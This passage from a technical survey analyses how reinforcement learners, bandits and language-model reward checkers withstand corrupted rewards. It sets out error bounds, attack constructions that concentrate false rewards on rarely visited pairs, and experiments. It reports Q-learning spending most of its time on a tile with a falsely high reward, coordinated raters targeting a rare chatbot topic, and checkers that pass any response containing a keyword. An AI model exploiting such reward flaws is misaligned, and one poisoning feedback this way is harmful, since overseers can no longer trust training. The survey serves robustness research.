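The proof uses the same contraction argument as in the synchronous case. If the estimate of the Bellman operator is off by at most Δ in every epoch, the initial error d₀ contributes at most d₀/T to the final error, and the estimation errors contribute at most Δ/(1−γ). With high probability, every state-action pair is visited at least λ_min H/2 times in each epoch. Rare visits increase Δ by adding sampling noise, but they do not raise the expected share of false rewards.

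Theorem 2 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final error is at most

d₀/T + O( σ̃ √(log T log(NT/δ)) / ((1−γ)^{5/2} √(λ_min T)) ) + max{ O(σ̃ε_Y/(1−γ)²), O(σ̄√ε_R/(1−γ)) }.

N is the number of pairs, σ̄ bounds the rewards' standard deviation, and σ̃ is the larger of σ̄ and the bound on the mean rewards. When the adversary falsifies only rewards, the last term matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the earlier simulated world with 25 states and 10 actions, at ε = 0.1%, the corruption term falls from at least 59 to about 0.24, ignoring constants. The statistical term also improves, so the number of steps needed for a given accuracy now grows as 1/λ_min, as in the best results for clean data, instead of 1/λ_min³.

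The theorem assumes that each state is an independent draw from the path's long-run distribution. Maity and Mitra make this assumption to simplify the presentation, and they expect that the blocking arguments from their earlier papers would extend the analysis to a single path. If the learner again kept only every τ-th observation, it would need about τ times as many steps.

Because BR-Async-Q starts afresh in every epoch, it has to store only one epoch's data at a time, but it needs many more steps. With 250 equally visited pairs, ε_R = 1%, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the theorem formally requires about 180 million steps. But the trimmed mean's cut-offs cross unless a pair has about 13,000 rewards within one epoch, and there are more than 400 epochs, so the run must last about 1.4 billion steps. Robust Async-Q, which keeps all its rewards, had usable cut-offs after about 2.5 million steps in a similar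 example.

### False next states

A false next state does limited harm because it must be one of the environment's states, so its value is an entry of the table. The threshold on the reward estimates limits every entry to an absolute value of at most B = 3Cσ̃/(1−γ). A plain average of the stored next-state values is therefore enough, and the clipping to the range from −B to B in the paper's algorithm never changes them. If a fraction ε_Y of the reported next states are false, they shift the average by at most 2Bε_Y. Dividing by 1−γ again gives the term σ̃ε_Y/(1−γ)².

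For long horizons, the state term is the larger corruption term. If both corruption probabilities are 1% and σ̄ = σ̃ = 1, the state and reward terms are both 1 at γ = 0.9, ignoring constants. At γ = 0.99, the state term is 100 and the reward term is 10. If mean rewards are at most 1, no true value exceeds 100 at this γ, so the guarantee is useless.

The paper gives no lower bound for corrupted states, but a small example shows that the learner can't avoid an error of this order. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the only other state gives no reward and can't be left. In environment 1, the learner always stays in the rewarding state, and the adversary reports a move to the other state whenever it can. In environment 2, the learner moves with probability ε_Y/(1−ε_Y) at each step, and the adversary reports that it stayed whenever it can. The learner sees a move with probability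 ε_Y in both environments. At ε_Y = 1% and γ = 0.9, the rewarding state has a value of 10 in environment 1 and about 9.17 in environment 2, so any estimate is off by at least 0.41 in one of them. When ε_Y is small compared with 1−γ, the difference between the two values is about γε_Y/(1−γ)².

This argument requires separate samples. In the paper's model, the adversary falsifies the reported next state, but the learner always sees its current state correctly. On a single path, the true next state becomes the current state one step later, so the learner could wait for it and ignore the false report. State corruption would be a threat on a path if the adversary could also falsify the current state, but the theorem does not cover that case.

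### Simulations

Maity and Mitra compared BR-Async-Q with ordinary Q-learning in a grid world with 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5. Mean rewards lay between 0 and 10. The first test corrupted rewards and next states at the same rate, 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%. False rewards had a bias of −10⁶, false next states were uniformly random, and genuine rewards had variance 5. The second test raised both rates to 20%, with variances of 2, 5 and 10. The third used −10⁸ as the false reward and different rates for states and rewards, up to 1% and 2%. Each curve averages 100 runs. In all three tests, BR-Async-Q settled near Q* while ordinary Q-learning did badly.

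The last test varied the epoch length from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, with 50 epochs, false rewards of −10⁶ and 50 runs per curve. The theorem requires epochs of more than two million steps. The grid world has 4,000 state-action pairs, so even 10,000 steps give each pair an average of only 2.5 visits per epoch. The 20% test also exceeds the limit of about 4% for the trimmed mean under Huber contamination. The simulations suggest that the method works far outside its proven range, at least against false rewards that are easy to recognise. In all of them, the adversary could corrupt only randomly selected steps.

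### An adversary that chooses its moments

The result requires corruption to occur at random times. Maity and Mitra note that their Huber adversary controls what it injects but not when. On a single path, each step involves only one state-action pair, so an adversary that chooses when to act also chooses which pair to attack.

In a run of 100,000 steps with ε = 1%, a state-action pair visited on 0.5% of steps has about 500 rewards. If each reward were replaced independently with probability ε, about five of these would be false. An adversary that chooses which steps to corrupt can replace 1,000 rewards in the run, twice as many as it needs to replace all 500. The data then contain no information about the pair's mean reward, so no estimator can recover it.

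In general, the adversary has εT false rewards to spend on a pair with about λT visits, so it can falsify a share

ε/λ

of that pair's rewards, or all of them if ε exceeds λ. Recovery becomes impossible when this share reaches one half, as in the static model, which happens at ε = λ/2. For the pair in the example:

| ε | Budget over 100,000 steps | Largest false share for the pair | Can an estimator cope? |
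|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 2% | Yes, including the trimmed mean |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20% | The median of means can, the trimmed mean can't |
| 0.25% | 250 | 50% | No |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100% | No |

The rarest of N pairs accounts for at most 1/N of the steps, so ε = 1/(2N) is always enough to make recovery impossible. That is 0.2% for 250 pairs and 0.0125% for the 4,000 pairs in the grid world.

Below the point of failure, the lower bound for a mean applies with the local share in place of ε. The following deduction extends it to Q*, for a whole-run budget. Suppose a rarely tried action keeps the learner in the same state and pays much more than any alternative. The best policy repeats it for ever, so its value is again R/(1−γ). Let p = ε/(2λ), and suppose the action's reward is either always some constant, or that constant plus an extra σ/√p with probability p. The extra payments occur about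 εT/2 times in the data, which is half the budget, so the adversary can almost always erase them. The two mean rewards differ by σ√p, so any estimator can be off by at least

σ√(ε/(2λ)) / (2(1−γ)).

At ε = 0.1%, λ = 0.5% and γ = 0.9, this is about 1.6σ. If the adversary could falsify only 0.1% of the action's rewards, the same argument would give 0.11σ. Controlling the timing therefore multiplies the unavoidable error by about 1/√λ, until ε is so large that recovery fails altogether.

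A prefix budget hardly weakens the attack. If the adversary falsifies the reward on every visit to a pair with λ = 0.5%, it has falsified about 0.5% of the rewards at any stage of the run, which is within its allowance of 1%. It might have to leave a few of the earliest rewards unchanged. A separate budget for each pair would prevent the attack, as per-arm budgets do in some bandit models.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves the principle for data that the learner receives all at once. The data set consists of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The adversary inspects the data and replaces any fraction ε of these records. With N state-action pairs and episodes of H steps, no algorithm can guarantee a policy whose total reward falls short of the best by less than the order of NHε.

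Their argument starts from the fact that, among N pairs, at least one accounts for no more than 1/N of the records. With 250 pairs, that is at most 0.4% of the records, so an adversary with ε = 0.1% can falsify a quarter of that pair's rewards. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can make the pair look better by 0.25 per step. If another pair is really better by 0.125, the rare pair will look better by 0.125 after the attack, and the learner cannot tell whether the difference is genuine. Whichever pair it prefers, it may lose 0.125 per step, or 1.25 over ten steps.

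Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the number of means the learner has to estimate. Each pair is a separate estimation task, but the adversary can use its whole budget on one. Sampling all N pairs equally doesn't solve this, because each pair then gets only 1/N of the samples. The attack still works if the adversary changes only rewards and knows how often each pair occurs on average, without seeing the data. But the adversary must be able to target a pair, which it can't do if coin tosses decide which samples it can corrupt.

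The paper also gives an algorithm whose corruption error is proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures how well the data cover the environment. When the learner keeps a separate entry for each pair, ξ is the rarest pair's share of the data, so ε/ξ is again the local fraction. The dependence is linear rather than a square root because the reward noise is sub-Gaussian. The guarantee becomes useless once ε exceeds ξ.

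Two later papers find the same dependence on coverage. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) constructs a tree-shaped environment in which the adversary can erase every positive reward from the least-visited pair on the last level. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves an upper bound with a corruption term of CH/(T·Cov), where C is the total corruption over T samples and Cov measures coverage, and a lower bound that matches this term up to a factor of H.

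Batching creates another weakness, even for frequently visited pairs. BR-Async-Q discards each epoch's data and moves the table halfway toward its new estimate at every update, so the last four epochs carry about 94% of the weight on direct rewards. In the example with 1.4 billion steps, a 1% budget can falsify every reward in those epochs. A late burst within the prefix budget therefore defeats BR-Async-Q much as it defeats ordinary Q-learning. Robust Async-Q resists such a burst on well-visited pairs because it estimates each mean from the whole history.

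### When the adversary controls whole sources

The error need not persist if the corruption is confined to certain sources. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, study M agents that learn about the same environment and send their results to a central server. The adversary controls a fraction ε of the agents completely and knows all the data, but it cannot touch what the others collect. Every agent samples every pair in each of T rounds, and rewards contain no noise. Up to logarithmic factors, the final error is of order

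( 1/√M + √ε ) / ((1−γ)^{5/2}√T).

Both parts shrink to zero as T grows, although a fraction ε of the reports remain false for ever.

The reason is that each honest agent averages its own observations before reporting, so the spread of the honest reports shrinks as 1/√T. The server combines the reports with a median of means, which limits the shift the adversary can cause to about √ε times that spread. In the single-learner problem, the spread is the standard deviation of individual rewards, which more data cannot reduce. Ignoring constants, with 100 agents and ε = 5%, the corruption part of the bound is about 2.2 times the statistical part, but the combined bound is still about a third of the 1/√T scale for one honest agent working alone.

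## What happens when the learner's own policy decides which data it sees?

Maity and Mitra's guarantees for Q-learning assume a fixed rule for choosing actions. Under such a rule, false rewards can distort the Q-table, but they cannot change which state-action pairs the learner visits. Many learners choose actions using their current estimates, so a false reward also affects which data they collect next.

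Suppose action A pays 1 with probability 0.6, action B pays 1 with probability 0.5, and each pays 0 otherwise. A learner tries each action ten times, then uses the one with the higher average for the rest of 10,000 rounds. If A pays six times and B five, the adversary only has to change two of A's ones to zeros. The learner then chooses B for the remaining 9,980 rounds and gets no more data on A that could correct the mistake. If it had kept trying both equally often, the same two false rewards would have shifted A's average by only 0.0004.

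Research on this problem judges the learner by its policy instead of by the error in its Q-table. One measure is suboptimality, the difference in expected total reward between the best policy and the learner's final one. The other is regret, which adds up these differences over all T rounds or episodes:

Reg(T) = Σₜ [ μ(π*) − μ(πₜ) ]

Here πₜ is the policy used in round t, π* is the best policy, and μ is the expected total reward without corruption. In the example, the learner chooses B 9,990 times and each choice adds 0.1 to the regret, so its regret is 999. Average regret, Reg(T)/T, equals the expected suboptimality of a policy picked at random from those the learner used.

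### Policy gradients under strong contamination

Zhang and colleagues study an adversary that watches every step and may falsify rewards and next states in up to a fraction ε of the episodes. They prove that, for any algorithm, there is an environment in which it fails with probability at least 1/4 to find a policy within

ε/(2(1−γ))

of the best one, however much data it has. At ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, this is 0.5, where the largest possible value is 100.

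The proof uses two environments, each with three states. One state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and another gives no reward forever. From the starting state, action 2 leads to each of these with probability 1/2. Action 1 leads to the rewarding state with probability (1−ε)/2 in the first environment and (1+ε)/2 in the second, so the best action differs between them. In the first environment, the adversary can make action 1 look as it does in the second by redirecting some of its transitions to the rewarding state. With probability at least 1/2, the adversary's budget is enough for the whole run. The learner then receives the same data in both environments and must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

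Natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm, already tolerates some corruption. It describes each state-action pair by a vector of features φ(s,a). In each iteration it runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and fits a linear regression that predicts the total future reward from the features. If w is the vector of fitted weights, the new policy is

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(η w·φ(s,a)),

where η is a step size. Actions with higher predicted values become more likely.

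If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, one false episode can change the regression only slightly. Zhang and colleagues show that when a fraction ε_t of the episodes in iteration t are false, the mean-squared prediction error is of order ε_t for large batches, which adds a term of order √ε_t to the total loss. The algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from all its iterations, so the adversary gains nothing by concentrating false episodes in the late iterations. If 1% of all episodes are false, spreading them evenly across iterations gives an average √ε_t of 0.1, while putting them all into 1% of the iterations gives only 0.01.

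For an environment with a finite table of states, the resulting bound on suboptimality is of order

√( |A|κε/(1−γ)⁵ ),

where |A| is the number of actions. The algorithm doesn't need to know ε, and the number of states does not appear directly. The bound is weak for long horizons, though. With two actions, κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it falls below the largest possible value of 10 only when ε is under 0.05%, ignoring constants.

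The factor κ reflects the assumption that the learner can start episodes from a "reset distribution" that covers the states a good policy visits. This prevents false rewards from leading the learner permanently away from important states. κ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state, with actions there chosen uniformly, and how often the reset distribution supplies that state-action pair. Zhang and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that explores by itself, adding a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar states and actions. Its guarantee is of order d²ε^{1/7} for d features and requires settings suited to ε. At ε = 1%, ε^{1/7} is about 0.52, so the term exceeds 2 with two features.

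### Filtering out unlimited false rewards

If false rewards can have any size, a single episode can ruin an ordinary regression. The filtered policy gradient algorithm of Zhang and colleagues therefore uses SEVER, a robust regression method. After each fit, SEVER calculates how strongly each data point influences the fitted weights. It then filters these influences with the same spectral method used for estimating means, removes the points that the filter rejects, and fits the regression again.

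The mean-squared prediction error is now of order √ε, so the bound on suboptimality is of order ε^{1/4}. At ε = 1%, ε^{1/4} is about 0.32, compared with 0.1 for √ε. The guarantee still relies on the reset distribution, and it still doesn't require knowing ε.

Zhang and colleagues leave a gap between their lower bound of order ε and their upper bound of order ε^{1/4}. An argument that is not in their paper narrows this gap if the clean rewards may have heavy tails. Suppose each episode is a single choice between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action either always gives a reward of 0, or gives σ/√(ε/2) with probability ε/2 and 0 otherwise. Its mean reward in the second case is σ√(ε/2), but the adversary can almost always replace the nonzero rewards with 0 within its budget, so the learner usually cannot tell the two cases apart. If the safe action gives half that mean, the learner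 must lose σ√(ε/2)/2 per episode in one of the two cases. For σ = 1 and ε = 1%, this loss is 0.035, seven times as large as a loss of ε/2, which would be 0.005. The best possible dependence on ε for such rewards therefore lies between √ε and ε^{1/4}.

The experiments used six simulated robot-control tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, with ε = 1% and three random seeds. In false episodes, the adversary multiplied every reward by −δ. Zhang and colleagues tried seven values of δ from 1 to 64 and kept the most harmful one for each algorithm. TRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, failed completely in all six tasks at δ = 64. The filtered version performed as well as TRPO did on clean data, whether or not the filtered version was attacked. On the hardest task, Humanoid, TRPO withstood δ = 1, 2 and 4, which fits the theory for bounded corruption.

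In a further test with δ = 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards, while one trained with the filtered version still learned to run forwards. If false episodes were spread evenly, the average reward would be 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 times the true reward, so running backwards would look better. At δ = 64 the average would still be 0.35 times the true reward, so TRPO's failure there must have another cause, perhaps the extra variance from the false episodes.

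These tests were easier than the theoretical problem in two ways. The practical version of the algorithm received an upper bound on ε and by default removed twice that share of the data. The attack also used very large rewards, and the filter detected more of the false data as δ increased.

The learner's policy may also change the environment, as when users adapt to a recommendation system. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this case under Huber contamination. The learner repeatedly deploys a policy, fits a new one robustly to the contaminated data, and mixes in random exploration. The process converges to an approximately stable policy, which retraining would hardly change, with an error proportional to √ε.

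### Bandits and total corruption

A second line of research limits C, the total size of the changes to the rewards, instead of the fraction of false data. Its simplest setting is the bandit problem with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1. If the learner knows C, it can allow for a shift of up to C/n in an average of n rewards before it drops an arm. Lykouris and colleagues handle an unknown C by running several elimination algorithms side by side:

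1. The learner sets up about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers. Each has its own averages and its own list of remaining arms.
2. In each round it picks a layer at random: the first with probability about 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, and so on.
3. The chosen layer plays one of its remaining arms and records the reward. The other layers learn nothing from that round.
4. A layer drops an arm when its average is clearly below another's, after allowing for a small amount of corruption.
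5. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too.

The adversary must act before the learner picks a layer, so it cannot target the rounds in which a slow layer runs. The ninth layer runs in about one round out of 512, so if C = 500, it receives about one unit of corruption on average. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the method to a continuous range of arms and shows that, with high probability, layers slow enough for the true C receive corruption of at most order log(T/δ).

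The robust layers are slow to detect a bad arm. Let Δ be the difference in mean reward between a bad arm and the best one. Detecting this difference takes about log T/Δ² plays, so a layer that runs once every C rounds needs about C log T/Δ² rounds. In the meantime, the faster layers may keep playing the bad arm, adding Δ to the regret each time. The regret can therefore reach about C log T/Δ, and the proven bound has further factors of K and log T.

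In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar gave an algorithm, BARBAR, for which corruption adds a term of order KC to the regret instead of multiplying it by C. BARBAR never drops an arm. It divides the run into epochs and plays each arm in inverse proportion to the square of its estimated Δ from the previous epoch. It then re-estimates every arm from the new data alone, so an arm that looked bad because of corruption can recover. In a hard problem with four arms and a million rounds, the regret without corruption is of order 2,000, and BARBAR keeps that order up to about C = 500. The earlier bound is of order 8,000C, which reaches the number of rounds at C = 125.

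BARBAR sets the lengths of its epochs using the estimated differences, so the adversary can manipulate the lengths. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) fixes the lengths in advance and gives the spare plays to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. This removes the factor K from the corruption term, up to logarithmic factors. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) uses neither layers nor epochs. After one corrupted round, its expected probability of playing a bad arm rises and then gradually falls again. Several corrupted rounds close together add no more regret than the sum of what each would add separately.

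A term of order C is unavoidable when regret is measured with the true rewards. Suppose one of two arms always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The adversary can report 0 for both arms during the first C rounds, which uses all of the corruption allowed. The learner learns nothing about which arm is better in those rounds, so its expected regret is at least C/2 for one of the two possible arrangements.

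Some papers instead measure regret with the rewards after corruption, so those rounds add nothing to it. The corruption term can then be of order √C in some problems. In linear bandits, an arm's mean reward is a linear function of known features. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves such a guarantee for certain linear bandits and shows that it cannot hold for all of them. One counterexample forces regret of order C^{2/3} when C is about 0.09√T, and variants of it raise the exponent towards 1.

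Making an algorithm robust to an unknown C can worsen its performance on clean data. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tests this in a problem where choices also use up limited resources. The highest level of corruption raised relative regret by 1.3 percentage points for the adaptive method and 2.6 for a non-robust method. But the adaptive method also had noticeable extra regret regardless of the corruption level, so its total regret was not necessarily lower.

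### Episodic learning

In 2019 Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun extended the layered approach to episodic reinforcement learning, with corruption of both rewards and transitions. For an environment with a finite table of states, the regret is of order (1+C)√T + C², leaving out all other factors. Chen, Du and Jamieson later improved this to √T + C², with an algorithm that is too slow to use in practice. Wei and colleagues reached √T + C without knowing C, which matches the known lower bound in both C and T. For a million episodes, with total rewards between 0 and 1, these formulas give the following average regret:

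| C | Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun | Chen, Du and Jamieson | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | Over 1 | Over 1 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | Over 1 | Over 1 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | Over 1 | Over 1 | 0.101 |

A value over 1 says nothing, because no policy can lose more than 1 per episode.

Wei and colleagues treat an unknown corruption level C as a model selection problem. The learner has several base algorithms, each designed for a different assumed level. Assuming a higher level makes an algorithm more robust but increases its regret on clean data. In every episode the learner picks one algorithm at random and follows it. If an algorithm with a low assumed level trails a more cautious one in reward by more than its guarantee permits, its assumption must be wrong and the learner stops using it.

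They also improve the first term to min(1/Δ, √T), where Δ is now the difference between the best and second-best policies. With Δ = 0.1 and a million episodes, this reduces the term from 1,000 to 10. Their paper left open whether 1/Δ can be replaced by a finer measure of the gaps at individual states while keeping the additive C.

Large environments described by linear features are harder. Wei and colleagues give a computationally efficient algorithm with regret of order √((1+C)T) and an inefficient one with regret of order √T + C. Over a million episodes with C = 10,000, the average regret per episode is about 0.1 for the efficient algorithm and 0.011 for the inefficient one.

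### From total corruption to a fraction of the data

To compare these results with strong contamination, suppose the adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the episodes and adds at most 1 to C each time. Then C is at most εT, and the bound on average regret becomes

(√T + εT)/T = 1/√T + ε.

The first term vanishes as T grows, but ε remains. At ε = 1%, the learner may keep losing about 0.01 per episode indefinitely. This loss is linear in ε, whereas the guarantee for natural policy gradient is of order √ε.

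The formula leaves out factors that can be large. For finite tables, the base algorithm's corruption term is multiplied by the number of state-action pairs and by a power of the episode length H. With 250 pairs and ε = 1%, the first factor alone raises the average to 2.5, so the bound is useless. An adversary that also falsifies transitions can add up to 2H to C in each episode. Natural policy gradient avoids the dependence on the number of states by assuming a good reset distribution.

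The calculation depends on bounded corruption, since a single enormous false reward can push C above T and make the bound useless. Clipping rewards to a known range prevents this, and Wei and colleagues note that a slightly wider range works for sub-Gaussian noise. If the rewards have heavy tails, no such range exists, and the example with safe and risky actions shows that the loss can be of order √ε even with unlimited data.

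### Learning from a contaminated data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a recorded data set and cannot collect more. The strong contamination model applies almost unchanged, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) also uses it for preference data. The data's coverage of state-action pairs limits the learner, because the adversary can target rare pairs.

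Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for well-covered data has a corruption term of order ε/ξ, where ξ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. If some pairs never occur, ξ is zero and the guarantee is useless. For that case, their algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it uses robust regression to predict the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty that is larger for pairs with fewer records, so the learner avoids actions with little data.

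For a finite table, the penalty for a pair with share ν of the data is of order H√(ε/ν). With H = 1 and ε = 1%, this is 0.2 for a pair that makes up a quarter of the data and 1 for a pair that makes up 1%. An earlier penalty of order Hε/ν is smaller for common pairs (0.04 for the pair with a quarter of the data) but grows much faster as coverage worsens.

The learner now needs data only on the actions of one good policy. If κ is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the data set, the loss from corruption grows as √(κε). The learner doesn't need to know κ, but it needs an upper bound on ε, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can do without one when coverage is partial.

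The argument uses two arms. Suppose 10% of the records concern arm 1 and show an average reward of 1, while the rest concern arm 2 and show an average of 0.5. If the data are clean, arm 1 is better. But arm 1 may always give a reward of 0, and an adversary with ε = 10% may have changed every one of its records. A learner that does well on all clean data sets must choose arm 1, so in the second case it loses 0.5 per round, even though 90% of the data concern the better arm.

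A learner that collects its own data can avoid this trap by trying both arms equally often. Each arm then accounts for half the data, so an adversary with ε = 10% can falsify at most 20% of the rewards for arm 1. Choosing its own data makes the learner more vulnerable to early false rewards, but it also lets the learner gather more evidence where the adversary has concentrated its budget.

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) studies environments with more features than records, where only a few of the features, s out of d, affect the rewards and transitions. When the data cover only one good policy, the paper reduces a corruption term from order √(dκε) to √(sκε), ignoring dependence on the episode length. With d = 10,000, s = 10, κ = 1 and ε = 1%, the term falls from 10 to 0.32. This improvement requires a regression method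 that searches for the best subset of features, which is intractable in general. A fast alternative has a squared prediction error of order √ε instead of ε.

With good coverage, Tran and colleagues' corruption term is of order s√ε/ξ, compared with √d·ε/ξ for the earlier methods. The two terms are equal in the same example, so sparsity helps there mainly by reducing the number of records the learner needs. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* gives upper and lower bounds that suggest the corruption term is already tight when corruption is measured by its total size.

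Experiments use much more corruption than these theorems allow. *ADG* (2025), which tries to repair a corrupted data set before learning from it, tests robot-control tasks at 30% corruption. Some of its tests keep only 10% or 1% of the records, because earlier work found that corruption does more harm when data are scarce. At 30% corruption, the guarantee for well-covered data fails with as few as four state-action pairs, since the rarest of the four makes up at most 25% of the records.

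## Which real reward errors fit the model?

The guarantees so far apply to a real system only if false rewards are a small share of the data. If the learner keeps a separate list of rewards for each state-action pair, false rewards must also be a small share of every list. Maity and Mitra motivate their work with faulty vehicle sensors, fake users who skew recommendation systems, and human feedback that is biased or malicious. Whether these errors are rare enough depends on the particular system.

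Suppose a robot's reward sensor misreads 1% of the time, regardless of what the robot is doing. If the misreadings are independent, this is Huber contamination, and about 1% of the rewards in any long list are false. A loose cable would instead cause misreadings in bursts. A whole-run budget still covers these, but a proof that assumes independent errors no longer applies.

Malicious raters fit the model if the system assigns answers to raters at random. Suppose 3% of the people who rate a chatbot's answers want to mislead it, and everyone rates the same number of answers. Then about 3% of the ratings on any large topic come from malicious raters, even if they coordinate. If raters can choose what to rate, that 3% can all rate answers on one rare topic and outnumber the honest raters there.

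A partly compromised reward log fits the model most closely. An intruder who can read every recorded reward but edit only 2% of the entries is almost exactly the adversary of the strong contamination model. Knowing how many entries the intruder could have edited then gives the bound on ε.

### Rewards that are always wrong in certain states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. They define a corrupt reward Markov decision process, which adds a corruption function C to the usual states, actions, transitions and true rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state. In state s, where the true reward is Ṙ(s), the learner observes

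R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In an ordinary state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1.

C does not change over time, so a thousand visits to the shower produce a thousand rewards of 1. Their trimmed mean and median are both 1. If the robot spent 0.5% of its time there, the false rewards would fit within an overall budget of 1%. But the local fraction (ε/λ in the earlier analysis) would be 1, so no trimming of the shower's data could recover the true reward.

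The overall share of false rewards doesn't stay small either, because the learner seeks them out. Everitt and colleagues tested Q-learning on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, and a corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. After a million steps, the average observed reward was 0.923 and the average true reward was below 0.01. These averages differ only because of the corrupt tile, so Q-learning must have spent about 91% of its time there, receiving false rewards, although that tile was only 4% of the grid.

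Without some limit on C, no learner can do well. Everitt and colleagues prove that every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. For any environment, they construct a second one with true rewards 1 − Ṙ(s) and a corruption function that produces the same observations. The learner behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so it can't do well in both. The robot could ignore the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one.

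Limiting the number of corrupt states does not guarantee that a learner does well, even if it can reach any state and stay there and high rewards are common. Under these assumptions, Everitt and colleagues construct environments with n potentially corrupt states in which a learner that maximises observed reward loses 1 − 1/n per step. With 25 such states, the loss is 0.96 out of a possible 1. A Bayesian learner that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones does no better. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one that looks best, and corrupting just two states can make the worst state look best.

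### Why richer data helps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so the robot has nothing to check the shower's reading against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which the learner can receive a report about one state while it is in another. For example, a person in the kitchen can tell the robot what showering is worth, and the short circuit doesn't affect what the robot hears there.

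If at most q states corrupt the reports received there, and the learner can receive reports about the shower in more than 2q states, most of those reports must be correct. For q = 3, seven states are enough. One state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, is also enough. The extra reports bring the share of false evidence about the shower back below one half, which is also the limit in the static model.

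Everitt and colleagues suggest getting reports about the reward in other states from stories about human values and from a supervisor's careful evaluations. Watching an expert act helps less, because an action reveals little about states far from the current one. The majority vote also assumes that the error depends on where the learner is, so it can't correct a supervisor who misjudges showers and gives the same wrong answer in every room.

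When no such data is available, a learner can limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least some threshold. Under the assumptions above, and with a suitable threshold, its regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states. This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, and 0.36 for one in 25. The guarantee depends on high rewards being common. On the grid with a single good tile, they aren't, and the agent with the recommended threshold earned a true reward of only 0.05. With four good tiles it earned 0.77.

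Later researchers kept the framework and looked for additional structure. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) studies how to detect one kind of corruption. It also notes that the framework covers rewards learned from human preferences, or from experts who make mistakes. Researchers have since run many experiments on such errors in language model training, mostly without using the formalism.

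### Faulty checkers in language-model training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models to reason by having an automatic checker grade their answers. The model writes several responses to a question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 if it matches an answer key or passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

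Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of checker errors and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors are the mildest. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong response with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻. If r* is the correct reward, the expected reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

Subtracting the group's average removes the first term, so the errors only shrink the difference between correct and incorrect responses. If the checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, the difference falls to a fifth of its original size, but correct responses still score higher on average.

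The experiments below mostly agree with this, although none of them involves an adversary:

| Experiment | Kind of error | Share corrupted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi | Random: all verdicts reversed on some questions | 40% of questions | 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
| Egashira and colleagues | Random: false acceptances or false rejections | 20% or 50% of the responses at risk | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
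| Egashira and colleagues | Systematic: any response containing a keyword passes | Changes during training | Plateau or collapse, depending on the keyword |
| Zhu and Kang | Systematic: answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes | 10% to 100% of questions | 1.5% to 9.8% below clean training |
| Zhu and Kang | Systematic: human mistakes in database queries | 62% of questions | 5.7% to 12.1% below training on corrected data |

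Lv and colleagues got their result with a Qwen model. When they reversed the verdicts on 30% of questions, a Llama model collapsed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

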